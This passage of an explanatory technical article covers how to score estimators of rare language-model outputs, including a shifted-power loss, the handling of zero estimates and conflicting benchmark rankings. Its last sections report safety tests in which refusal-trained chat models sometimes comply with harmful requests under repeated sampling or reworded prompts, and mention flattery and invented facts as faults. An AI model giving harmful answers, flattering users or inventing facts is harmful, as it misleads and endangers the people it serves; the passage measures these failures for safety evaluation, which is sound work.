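This is consistent with properness, which treats p as uncertain and the report as a choice, whereas the example holds p fixed and lets the estimate vary around it. Suppose someone sees only one output x and has to report a number. If every order of magnitude for p seemed equally likely to them beforehand, their beliefs about ln p are now centered on ln x with a standard deviation of ln 10. The mean of their beliefs about p is then 14.2x, which is the inflated estimate, while x is only the geometric mean. A proper score rewards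 them for reporting the mean, which they should report anyway.

The right correction depends on what the person knew beforehand. Suppose that earlier events had probabilities centered on 10⁻⁷, with the same factor-of-ten spread as the estimator's noise. After seeing x, the person's beliefs about ln p are centered halfway between ln x and ln 10⁻⁷, with half the variance of the noise, and the best report is 3.8 times the geometric mean of x and 10⁻⁷. An output of 10⁻⁹ should therefore be raised by a factor of 38, to 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, while an output of 10⁻⁵ should be lowered to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The expected loss falls to 1.33, half the loss under the constant factor of 14.2.

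The corrected estimate in this example has the form ax^c with c = 1/2, so Wu and Hilton's fitted curve, ax^c + b, can make exactly this correction, including any upward shift needed to account for a method's noise. Without such a fit, a method that already tends to overestimate has an advantage. Parulekar and Liu observed this with Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of a model's internal activations as if they were independent. They describe its upward bias as a natural safeguard against the heavy penalties for underestimates.

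Inflating an output of zero does not help, because zero multiplied by 14, or by any other constant, is still zero, and the loss is still infinite.

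## A loss that stays finite at zero

Researchers can compare estimators that return zeros by changing the loss instead of the estimates. Parulekar and Liu built the shifted-power loss for this purpose. It is a proper loss with a finite penalty at q = 0 and an adjustable balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates.

### Building the loss

Itakura–Saito loss adds up the cost of wrong choices at every threshold t between p and q, with a weight of 1/t² on each. For an estimate of zero, the sum runs all the way down to t = 0, where the weights grow so fast that the total is infinite. Parulekar and Liu replace 1/t² with

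(t + ε)^(−α),

where ε is a tiny positive number called the shift. This weight never exceeds ε^(−α), so the total stays finite. The loss for one event is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where the integral runs from p to q. If q is below p, the integral runs backwards over negative values, and the result is still positive. The exponent α sets how steeply the weight rises towards zero, and so how much more an underestimate costs.

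Substituting s = t + ε shows what the shift does. It adds ε to both the truth and the estimate, then applies the unshifted loss to the two sums. At α = 2, for example, the loss is

(p + ε)/(q + ε) − ln((p + ε)/(q + ε)) − 1,

which is Itakura–Saito loss with p + ε and q + ε in place of p and q.

When ε = 0, setting α = 0 makes the weight 1 everywhere and gives half the squared error, while setting α = 2 makes the weight 1/t² and gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

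At other values of α, the same relative error costs different amounts at different probabilities. Multiplying p and q by a number c multiplies the unshifted loss by c^(2−α). At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low therefore costs 100 times more at p = 10⁻⁵ than at p = 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu cancel this effect by weighting each event when they average over N events:

(1/N) · Σ p^(α − 2 − γ) · B(p, q).

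With γ = 0, an error of a given ratio counts the same at every p, except for a small distortion from ε. A positive γ gives rarer events extra weight, which Parulekar and Liu call a rarity premium. At γ = 1, the extra weight is 1/p.

Patton derived the unshifted family in 2007, before it was used for language models. He proved that, under smoothness conditions, it contains every loss that is minimized on average by forecasting the mean and that changes only by a constant factor when the units of measurement change. He also showed that the choice of α matters in practice. Using α = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 5, he compared two common forecasts of the daily variance of IBM's share price over 2,500 trading days. One was a plain average over the last 60 days, and the other gave recent days more weight. The difference was statistically significant only at α = 2, where the forecast that favored recent days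 did better. Under squared error, the plain average was slightly ahead.

### How α sets the balance

Parulekar and Liu prove that α = 3/2 treats equal factors up and down alike. Take the weighted loss with ε = 0 and γ = 0, and write t as u·p, so that p drops out. An estimate m times too high costs

∫ (u − 1) · u^(−α) du, from 1 to m,

and an estimate m times too low costs

∫ (1 − u) · u^(−α) du, from 1/m to 1.

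Replacing u with 1/u in the integral for the underestimate turns it into

∫ (u − 1) · u^(−α) · u^(2α − 3) du, from 1 to m.

The two costs now differ only by the factor u^(2α − 3). At α = 3/2 this factor is 1 for every u, so both costs equal 2(√m + 1/√m − 2). If α is above 3/2, the factor is greater than 1 and grows with u, so underestimates cost more and the gap widens as the error grows. If α is below 3/2, overestimates cost more.

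| α | 2 times too low | 2 times too high | 10 times too low | 10 times too high | Cost ratio at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 40.5 | 0.41 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 284 | 0.16 | 1,750 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.04 | 17,500 | 0.05 | 350,000 |

The ratio rises steeply. At α = 3 it is exactly m², so an estimate a thousand times too low incurs a million times the loss of one a thousand times too high.

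The shift is necessary only because evaluators want to penalize underestimates heavily. When α is below 1, the penalty at zero is finite even with ε = 0. At α = 0, for example, the weighted loss is half of the relative squared error (q/p − 1)². *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* rejects relative squared error for rare events partly because the penalty for an underestimate never exceeds 1, even for an estimate of zero, while the penalty is 81 for an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 for one a hundred times too high.

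Evaluators can also choose α by deciding how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates of the same factor. For every α, the ratio of the two penalties approaches 1 as the error shrinks, so evaluators must also specify the smallest error at which their chosen ratio must hold. The ratio at that error increases with α, so a computer can find the right value by bisection. For example, penalizing underestimates at least 19 times as heavily requires an α of about 2.45 if the ratio must hold for errors of a factor of 10 or more, and about 4.7 if it must hold from a factor of 2. With a positive ε, Parulekar and Liu advise choosing α somewhat above the calculated value, because the shift slightly weakens the asymmetry.

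They also suggest settings for four uses:

| Use | α | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods without favoring either kind of error | 1.5 | 0 |
| Overseeing the safety of a product | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0 |
| Stress-testing on the rarest events | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Auditing catastrophic risks | 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 |

The audit settings are meant for users who will accept many false alarms if that reduces underestimation of the rarest events. They have a side effect that makes them risky for ranking methods. When α is above 2, the cost of an overestimate can never exceed

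1/((α − 1)(α − 2)),

however large the overestimate is. At α = 4 this ceiling is 1/6. A program that ignored the model and reported a probability of 1 for every event would therefore lose at most 1/6 per event, the same as an estimator that was always 1.5 times too low. An estimator that was always 2 times too low would lose 0.83 per event and rank below the useless program. The break-even underestimate is a factor of (α − 1)/(α − 2), which is 2 at α = 3 and only 1.25 at α = 6. The rarity premium does not help, since it multiplies both penalties for an event by the same amount.

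Because the weights depend on the true probability p, they also affect what a forecaster who is unsure of p should report. The mean is the best report only when the weight p^(α − 2 − γ) is constant, which requires γ = α − 2. Suppose again that a forecaster gives even odds to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Under the settings for comparing methods (α = 1.5, γ = 0), the best report is 10⁻⁷, the geometric mean. In an audit with α = 4 and γ = 2, it is the mean, 5 × 10⁻⁶. With α = 3 and γ = 2, also within the audit range, the weight is 1/p and the best report falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹.

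### Choosing the shift

The shift distorts the loss most when t is small compared with ε, which happens for large underestimates of the rarest events. If an estimate is m times too low, every t in the integral is at least p/m, so

t + ε ≤ t · (1 + mε/p).

The shift therefore divides the loss by at most (1 + mε/p)^α. For overestimates the effect is smaller. Parulekar and Liu turn this into a theorem. The evaluator chooses a tolerance η, the smallest true probability p_min and the largest error factor m_max that the guarantee should cover. If

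ε ≤ (p_min/m_max) · ((1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1),

then for every p from p_min up, and every error up to a factor of m_max in either direction, the weighted loss with γ = 0 is at most a fraction η below its unshifted value.

With p_min = 10⁻⁹, m_max = 10 and η = 5%, the bound is 3.5 × 10⁻¹² at α = 1.5, the value that Parulekar and Liu use. At α = 2 it is 2.6 × 10⁻¹², but they use 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ because they also want underestimates to cost more than matching overestimates when the errors are small. Another of their theorems guarantees this if

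ε < (p_min/m_max) · (R^(1/α) − 1),

where R is the unshifted cost ratio at the smallest error of interest. At α = 2, a smallest error of 1% gives R = 1.0067 and a bound of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. They also offer a rule of thumb, ε = 0.01 · p_min/m_max, which gives 10⁻¹² here.

To check the theory, they computed the loss for made-up probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, with estimates from a tenth to ten times the true value. The distortion stayed below 5%, so in that range the loss treats equal ratios almost equally.

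### What a zero costs

An estimate of zero lies far outside that range. Setting q = 0 and α = 2 gives a penalty of

p/ε − ln(1 + p/ε).

For ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, the table compares this penalty with those for other underestimates.

| Estimate | Loss at p = 10⁻⁹ | Loss at p = 10⁻⁵ | Loss without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 6.67 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| 1,000 times too low | 745 | 992 | 992 |
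| 1 million times too low | 3,013 | 968,000 | 1 million |
| Zero | 3,022 | 30 million | infinite |

The penalties at the two probabilities differ by less than half a percent when the estimate is ten times too low, but by a factor of 10,000 when the estimate is zero. The theorem still holds, because it covers only estimates that are too low by a factor of at most m_max, and a zero is too low by an infinite factor. As m_max grows, the permitted ε shrinks towards zero, and the penalty for a zero estimate rises back towards infinity.

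The same thing happens at any α above 1. When p is much larger than ε, the weighted penalty for a zero with γ = 0 is approximately

(p/ε)^(α − 1)/(α − 1).

At α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 when p = 10⁻⁹ and 3,400 when p = 10⁻⁵. At α = 4, the loss is a trillion times larger when p = 10⁻⁵ than when p = 10⁻⁹.

These differences can dominate an average. Suppose two estimators are each evaluated on 256 tokens. The first returns zero for one token with p = 10⁻⁵, the second returns zero for 100 tokens with p = 10⁻⁹, and both are perfect on the rest. At α = 2, the average loss is about 118,000 for the first and about 1,200 for the second.

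A zero estimate hides 10,000 times as many failures for the more likely event, which could justify a higher penalty there. But an estimate ten times too low also hides 10,000 times as many failures there, and the loss is designed to penalize that error equally for both events. Setting γ = α − 1 makes the penalty for a zero almost the same at every p, but the loss then no longer treats ordinary errors equally. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low counts 10,000 times as much at p = 10⁻⁹ as at p = 10⁻⁵.

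The evaluator's choice of ε sets the size of these penalties. For p = 10⁻⁹ and α = 2, the penalty for a zero is about 3,000 with the ε that Parulekar and Liu use and about 1,000 with their rule of thumb. If the evaluator wants the rule of thumb to cover errors up to a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, ε drops to 10⁻¹⁴ and the penalty for the same estimate rises to 100,000. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, and they recalculated their results over four orders of magnitude of ε to see whether their rankings held.

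For zeros, the shift has nearly the same effect as replacing each zero with ε. At p = 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ has an ordinary Itakura–Saito loss of 3,021, and a zero has a shifted loss of 3,022. Unlike the floor in *AlphaBet*, the shift always penalizes rounding a tiny estimate down to zero, because lowering an estimate that is already too low always increases the loss.

*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) sets out a link between losses and decisions for forecasts of yes-or-no events, and that link suggests a less arbitrary way to pick ε. The shifted loss gives more weight to lower thresholds, but the weight levels off well below ε. At α = 2 and p = 10⁻⁹, about half of the penalty for estimating zero comes from thresholds below ε. With ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ and a harm of $1 trillion, those thresholds correspond to precautions costing less than 33 cents. An evaluator who knows the cheapest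 precaution that anyone would base on the estimate could set ε near the ratio of its cost to the harm. Most evaluators don't know that cost, and a value chosen this way might be too large to satisfy the theorem.

The September 2026 paper known for short as *Iterative Unalignment* avoids choosing ε by not averaging the losses. It runs an estimator many times on the same event, measures how many factors of ten separate each estimate from the truth, and reports the 95th percentile of those errors. A score of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. Zero estimates count as infinitely wrong, but the score stays finite as long as they make up less than 5% of the runs.

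For naive sampling, this condition gives the rule of three again. The chance of a zero falls to 5% after about 3/p trials, so the score is infinite with fewer trials than that. In tests on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the paper estimated that naive sampling needed about 92 million trials on average to reach a score of 1, for ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. This is about 3/p for p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. However, an estimator that returns zero in 4% of runs can score as well as one that never does.

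## How the treatment of zeros changes the ranking of estimators

Two papers have scored estimators of rare-event probabilities on the same small language models, and their rankings conflict. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beats Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), while Parulekar and Liu found that QLD wins by a wide margin. The most important difference between the papers is how they score an estimate of exactly zero.

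### The benchmark

In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wu and Hilton tested transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a model's top choice from its vocabulary of 48,262 tokens is one particular target token.

The inputs come from eight distributions, and in each one the tokens at different positions are independent. One produces hexadecimal characters, another English words in no particular order, and another "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by capital letters and punctuation.

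For each distribution, the targets are usually 256 tokens, picked at random from those whose measured probability over the 2³² reference samples lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which requires at least five appearances. Parulekar and Liu's counts add up to the full 2,048 targets for the one-layer model but only 1,951 and 1,927 for the larger ones, probably because some distributions had fewer than 256 eligible tokens. Since the benchmark leaves out tokens that never appeared, a zero estimate is always wrong, and an estimator gets no credit for assigning zero to an impossible output.

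With the budget of 65,536 runs, Wu and Hilton compared four estimators:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to work out how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's score, then draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.
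- QLD splits the model's activation just before the output layer into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It pairs the component from every sample with the remainder from every sample, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and reports the fraction in which the target has the highest score.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates the chance that the gap closes.

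Unlike ITGIS and MHIS, QLD and GLD can give a positive estimate without a triggering input.

### Scores with a fitted curve

Wu and Hilton fitted their curve, ax^c + b, separately for each method and input distribution before scoring the estimators with Itakura–Saito loss. They used leave-one-out testing, fitting the curve to 255 tokens, scoring the remaining one and repeating this for every token, so that a token's true probability could not influence its own score.

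| Estimator | Average loss after fitting, across model sizes |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling (ITGIS and MHIS) | 1.37 to 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 to 2.16 |
| Best constant | 2.49 to 2.62 |

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with linear functions. GLD barely beat the constant. Even the best average loss, 1.37, is about what an estimate ten times too high on every token would get.

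An answer in the forum discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* called this ranking a negative result for ARC's research agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, but added that these were only the first experiments. A later post on a different technique, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, cites the benchmark as finding that importance sampling performed best.

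The constant in the last row represents naive sampling, and a short calculation roughly reproduces its score. If the true probabilities spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, their ordinary mean is

(10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁹)/ln(10⁴) ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 10.9 times their geometric mean of 10⁻⁷. The expected loss of the best constant is the logarithm of that ratio, about 2.38. The measured losses are slightly higher because the targets lean towards the rare end. In the one-layer model, 23% of them appeared between 5 and 19 times in the reference samples, compared with 15% under an even spread. Repeating the calculation with Parulekar and Liu's counts of targets at each level of rarity gives 2.6 to 2.7. That is a little above the measured losses, as expected, because Wu and Hilton chose a separate constant for each input distribution.

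A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities cannot choose the best constant, but can compute a replacement for zero from the number of trials. With 65,536 trials and an even spread, the expected losses are about 3.5 for the Krichevskiy–Trofimov estimate, 4.1 for Laplace's rule and 5.15 for the rule of three. All three replace zero with a value near or above the top of the benchmark's range, so they overestimate most targets. The rule of three gives the largest value and so overestimates by the widest margin.

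### What the fit gives away

Parulekar and Liu object to the fit because it uses the true probabilities, but their own loss also uses them to compare each estimate with the truth, choose the shift ε and weight the events. Unlike their loss, however, the fit changes the estimator's outputs before scoring them.

One argument for the fit is that it has only three adjustable parameters for about 256 tokens, and leave-one-out testing makes overfitting hard. Another is that it separates consistent bias from other errors. An estimator that is always ten times too high is as useful as a perfect one to somebody who knows about the bias, and the fit scores the two equally.

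A tester might also be able to learn that bias without knowing the true probabilities of the rare events being tested. Parulekar and Liu tuned their own estimator on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure with little compute, and the tester could fit a curve to the same tokens. This would work if the bias stayed the same for rarer events, but QLD's overestimates grow as events become rarer.

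The defense is much weaker for zeros because the value of b that replaces them depends on how rare the missed events are, and a tester who got a zero does not know that.

Three hypothetical estimators show how much the treatment of zeros can affect the ranking. Suppose again that the true probabilities are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The last two columns use the shifted-power loss with the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu chose.

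| Estimator | Itakura–Saito loss after fitting | Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 | Shifted-power loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact when p is above 10⁻⁷, otherwise zero | 0.38 | 64 | 33,000 |
| Always ten times too high | 0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Always answers 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 | 4.6 | 9.9 |

The estimator that returns zero for half the tokens is much better than the constant estimator after fitting, although it is much worse without the fit. Both rankings are reasonable, because the estimator is excellent for identifying which events are relatively common, but it is dangerous to treat its zeros as true probabilities.

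### Scores without the fit

Parulekar and Liu rescored ITGIS, MHIS and QLD with the shifted-power loss and added an estimator of their own, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It adapts the step-by-step method that Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers, but works on the model's activations instead of its inputs.

GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score in each. It discards the worst 60%, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy randomly without letting it fall back below the cutoff for survival. Each round brings the activations closer to producing the target. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, which are 0.4 in every round except the last, so an event with p = 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

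The random moves follow a Student-t distribution that GA-AMLS fits to 65,536 ordinary activations. Extreme values are more common in this distribution than in a normal one. The estimate can be accurate only if the fitted distribution resembles the model's real activations far from the typical ones.

The table gives the average losses over the eight input distributions, with γ = 0.

| Estimator | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
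|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first place under the fit to last under the shifted-power loss. At α = 1.5, a program that answered zero for every token would score roughly 600. The methods that won under the fit do not score much better than that, and ITGIS on the four-layer model scores no better. Yet their fitted scores show that their outputs contain a good deal of information about which tokens are more probable. The fit rewards an estimator for that information and replaces its zeros without penalty, while the shifted-power loss penalizes every zero.

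The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD depends on α rather than on the treatment of zeros, because neither has to find a triggering input. At α = 1.5, where the loss is symmetric, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. At α = 2, QLD has the lower loss on all 24.

QLD has the lowest loss at α = 2 because it overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate 5,000 times too high and one 5,000 times too low both have a loss of 137. At α = 2, the loss is only 7.5 for the high estimate but about 5,000 for the low one. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth overall, but its errors vary more from token to token, and a few of its estimates are far too low.

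Many of those come from the hexadecimal inputs. On these inputs, GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 on the two-layer model at α = 1.5, against 66 for QLD. This distribution accounts for the near tie in the table, since over the other seven GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD 52. Parulekar and Liu traced the problem to the fitted distribution of activations. For 12 hexadecimal targets, they counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. There was one with their usual settings, 11 with a normal distribution, and none with a distribution that made extreme values even more common than their usual settings did.

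The two papers therefore rank two pairs of estimators differently, for different reasons. Importance sampling and QLD change places mainly because of how the scoring treats zeros, and QLD and GA-AMLS change places because of how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Calling one estimator the best means little without stating both the treatment of zeros and the relative penalty.

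### How a constant would have done

Under Parulekar and Liu's formula with α = 1.5, a program that ignored the model and always answered 10⁻⁷ would score about 4.6 on the benchmark, though they did not test this. The best average of any estimator is 17.

That comparison is unfair to the estimators, because a tester would not know that 10⁻⁷ is the middle of the benchmark's range. But the Krichevskiy–Trofimov estimate after 65,536 clean trials, 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, can be computed from the number of trials alone, and it would score about 40. That is better than QLD at all three model sizes and better than GA-AMLS on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the three formulas that use only the number of trials would score between about 4 and 6, below the lowest average for any estimator, QLD's 7.9.

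These formulas benefit from the design of Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Its most probable targets have p close to 1/n, so an estimate of about 1/n is never more than about 10,000 times too high and seldom too low. For targets with p = 10⁻¹⁵, the formulas' estimates would be billions of times too high, and the loss would be very large at α = 1.5 but only about 22 at α = 2.

The two sets of scores are consistent if the estimators are good at ranking tokens by probability but bad at estimating the probabilities themselves. After being fitted to known probabilities, importance sampling and QLD both beat the best constant, but their raw outputs mostly lose to a constant that needs no model. A developer could use the raw estimates to decide which failures to investigate first. To estimate how many failures to expect in a billion uses, the developer would first need a way to correct the estimates without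 knowing the true probabilities.

### Checks on the rescoring

Parulekar and Liu first checked how much their averages depend on ε. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS kept the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models at every ε, and the near tie on the two-layer model remained. At α = 2, QLD kept the lowest loss on all three models for every ε at or above the value they had chosen. The losses of the importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their ranking relative to the other two methods changed. The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD is therefore much less sensitive to ε than the last-place ranking of the importance sampling methods.

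A second check dealt with errors in the reference probabilities, which are large for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison using only tokens that appeared at least 20 times in the reference samples, and then at least 50 times, which keeps the relative standard error below about 22% and 14%, respectively. With these limits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. It stayed ahead when they gave rarer events more weight by setting γ to 1 or 2.

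The filter changes the result because it removes the tokens on which QLD does worst. The table shows the average loss at α = 1.5 for the rarest and most common groups of tokens.

| Model | Appearances in reference samples | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 5 to 19 | 139 | 18 |
| 1 layer | 2,000 or more | 14 | 13 |
| 2 layers | 5 to 19 | 108 | 18 |
| 2 layers | 2,000 or more | 15 | 89 |
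| 4 layers | 5 to 19 | 95 | 19 |
| 4 layers | 2,000 or more | 10 | 31 |

A loss of 139 corresponds to an estimate about 5,000 times too high. GA-AMLS also has the lower loss in all nine groups in between, so the noisiest reference values don't fully explain its advantage at α = 1.5. On the larger models, however, QLD is better for the most common events, which are the easiest for other methods to measure.

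Rerunning the estimators would not change much. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. An estimator that is badly wrong on a token will usually make the same error again, so averaging repeated runs does not remove the error, and close agreement between runs is not evidence that the estimate is right.

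Three other differences between the papers complicate the comparison. One is a mistake in the public code for QLD. The method picks its direction by searching for the smallest activation that makes the model output the target, and the code wrongly rejected some activations that only just met the conditions. Wu and Hilton acknowledge problems with numerical tolerances in a footnote. Parulekar and Liu corrected the error, which improved QLD's results, so part of QLD's rise in the ranking may come from the correction. Rerunning the original fit with the corrected code would separate this effect from the treatment of zeros.

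Another difference is tuning. Both importance sampling methods have a temperature that controls how strongly they favor promising inputs, and Parulekar and Liu kept the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned for their own benchmark. A temperature that produces a few more zeros but orders the other tokens better could score well with fitting and very badly without it. Choosing temperatures to avoid zeros might improve importance sampling's results under the shifted-power loss, but it would not help with events that the search cannot find.

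The last difference is the amount of computation. GA-AMLS moves 2,000 activations 900 times in every round, which comes to about 41 million evaluations of the output layer for an event with p = 10⁻⁹. Each estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as one from QLD and three to seven times as long as one from importance sampling. GA-AMLS also uses roughly 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS, or more, so its lead at α = 1.5 comes from using much more computation than the benchmark originally allowed. Naive sampling with several million runs of the model would use a comparable amount of arithmetic. It would measure the most common targets well but would still almost always return zero for p = 10⁻⁹.

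### Reporting zeros separately

Researchers can also leave zeros out of the loss and report separately how often they occur. Liu and colleagues do this for their sampling method, listing the share of runs that returned zero beside the relative error. In one comparison, they varied which of the model's internal activations guided the sampling. Most versions never returned zero, and the worst did so in 5% of runs.

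A separate column for the share of runs that return zero shows a failure that an average can hide, and it does not depend on ε or on knowing the true probabilities. It does not always settle which method is better, though. The version with zeros in 5% of runs had a relative error of 33%, while another version had no zeros and a relative error of 41%. A researcher choosing between them must still decide how much worse a zero is than an ordinary error.

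## What zeros in language model safety tests have hidden

Running chat models billions of times, as Wu and Hilton did with their small transformers, takes too much compute. Researchers can instead take prompts that looked safe in a small test and sample each one thousands of times, or use a less safe version of the model to estimate what the test missed.

Retesting is worthwhile because one failure is stronger evidence about a rare event than a test with no failures. In Kaur's 520-prompt comparison of harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5. When the rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it nearly doubles those odds. By Kaur's formula, a test with no harmful answers and a test with one are equally informative when the higher rate is about 1 in 750.

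### One answer or 10,000

Angell and colleagues gave five open chat models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, 313 such requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. None of the requests used jailbreak wording. For each request, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

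| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the greedy test found a single harmful answer, while repeated sampling found at least one for about 56 requests.

The columns differ in decoding method as well as number of answers. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, and that answer is not a random draw from those users would get. A request could have a harmless greedy answer and still get a harmful one in 30% of random samples, so part of the jump may come from the change of method. The number of samples also matters by itself, since for every model the share of requests with at least one harmful random answer rose steadily with more samples. Llama-3.1-8B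 looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe after that.

The judge's mistakes accumulate too. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one if it grades 10,000 of them. But even if every flag on Olmo's answers was a false alarm, the same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B would account for about 18% of requests, not 74%.

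### Estimates from a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues needed fewer answers because they used importance sampling, drawing from a less safe variant of the same model that often gives harmful answers. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

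Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, while naive sampling with the same number would give an estimate of zero 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues also tested two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The advantage over naive sampling was larger for the rarer fault. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

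Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant, but they extrapolate from it instead of reweighting its answers. They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 tries, then tried each one 100,000 times to see whether it ever would. By the rule of three, 100 tries without compliance are compatible with a compliance rate as high as 3%.

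Pernice and Aranguri blend the two models in proportions set by a number α, which runs from 0 for the less safe variant to 1 for the original model. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They therefore measure the rate at blends where compliance is common enough to count, fit a line to its logarithm and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.5, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, each step of 0.1 divides it by ten, and the forecast for the original model is 3 × 10⁻⁶. They warn that this straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold in other settings.

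The extrapolation distinguished requests that eventually got a compliant answer from the others as well as naive sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer tries. This was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher prediction than one from the second, with ties counting as half. Naive sampling scores poorly on AUROC because it estimates zero for most requests, so they tie.

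AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method would get the same score if all its predictions were 1,000 times too low. The 30-fold saving is therefore not comparable with Angell and colleagues' 10- to 20-fold saving, which is based on how close the estimates come to the reference probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri's method also beat importance sampling, but they drew those samples from the less safe variant without tuning it, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to reduce the error.

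### Forecasts for untested prompts

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero on the original wording and 14% on the most harmful rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

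The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked 100 of the requests with ordinary sampling. In 100 tries each, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 17% of the original requests and 64% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 11% and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

A developer therefore needs to forecast the risk from prompts that no one has tested. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of them has a probability above τ is

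1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the formula gave reliable predictions for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting new requests. The formula also still gives a zero estimate for any τ above the highest probability in the test set, because F(τ) is then 1 and the forecast risk is zero however many prompts users send.

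Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend the forecast beyond the highest observed value. They convert each test query's probability p of producing the behavior into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

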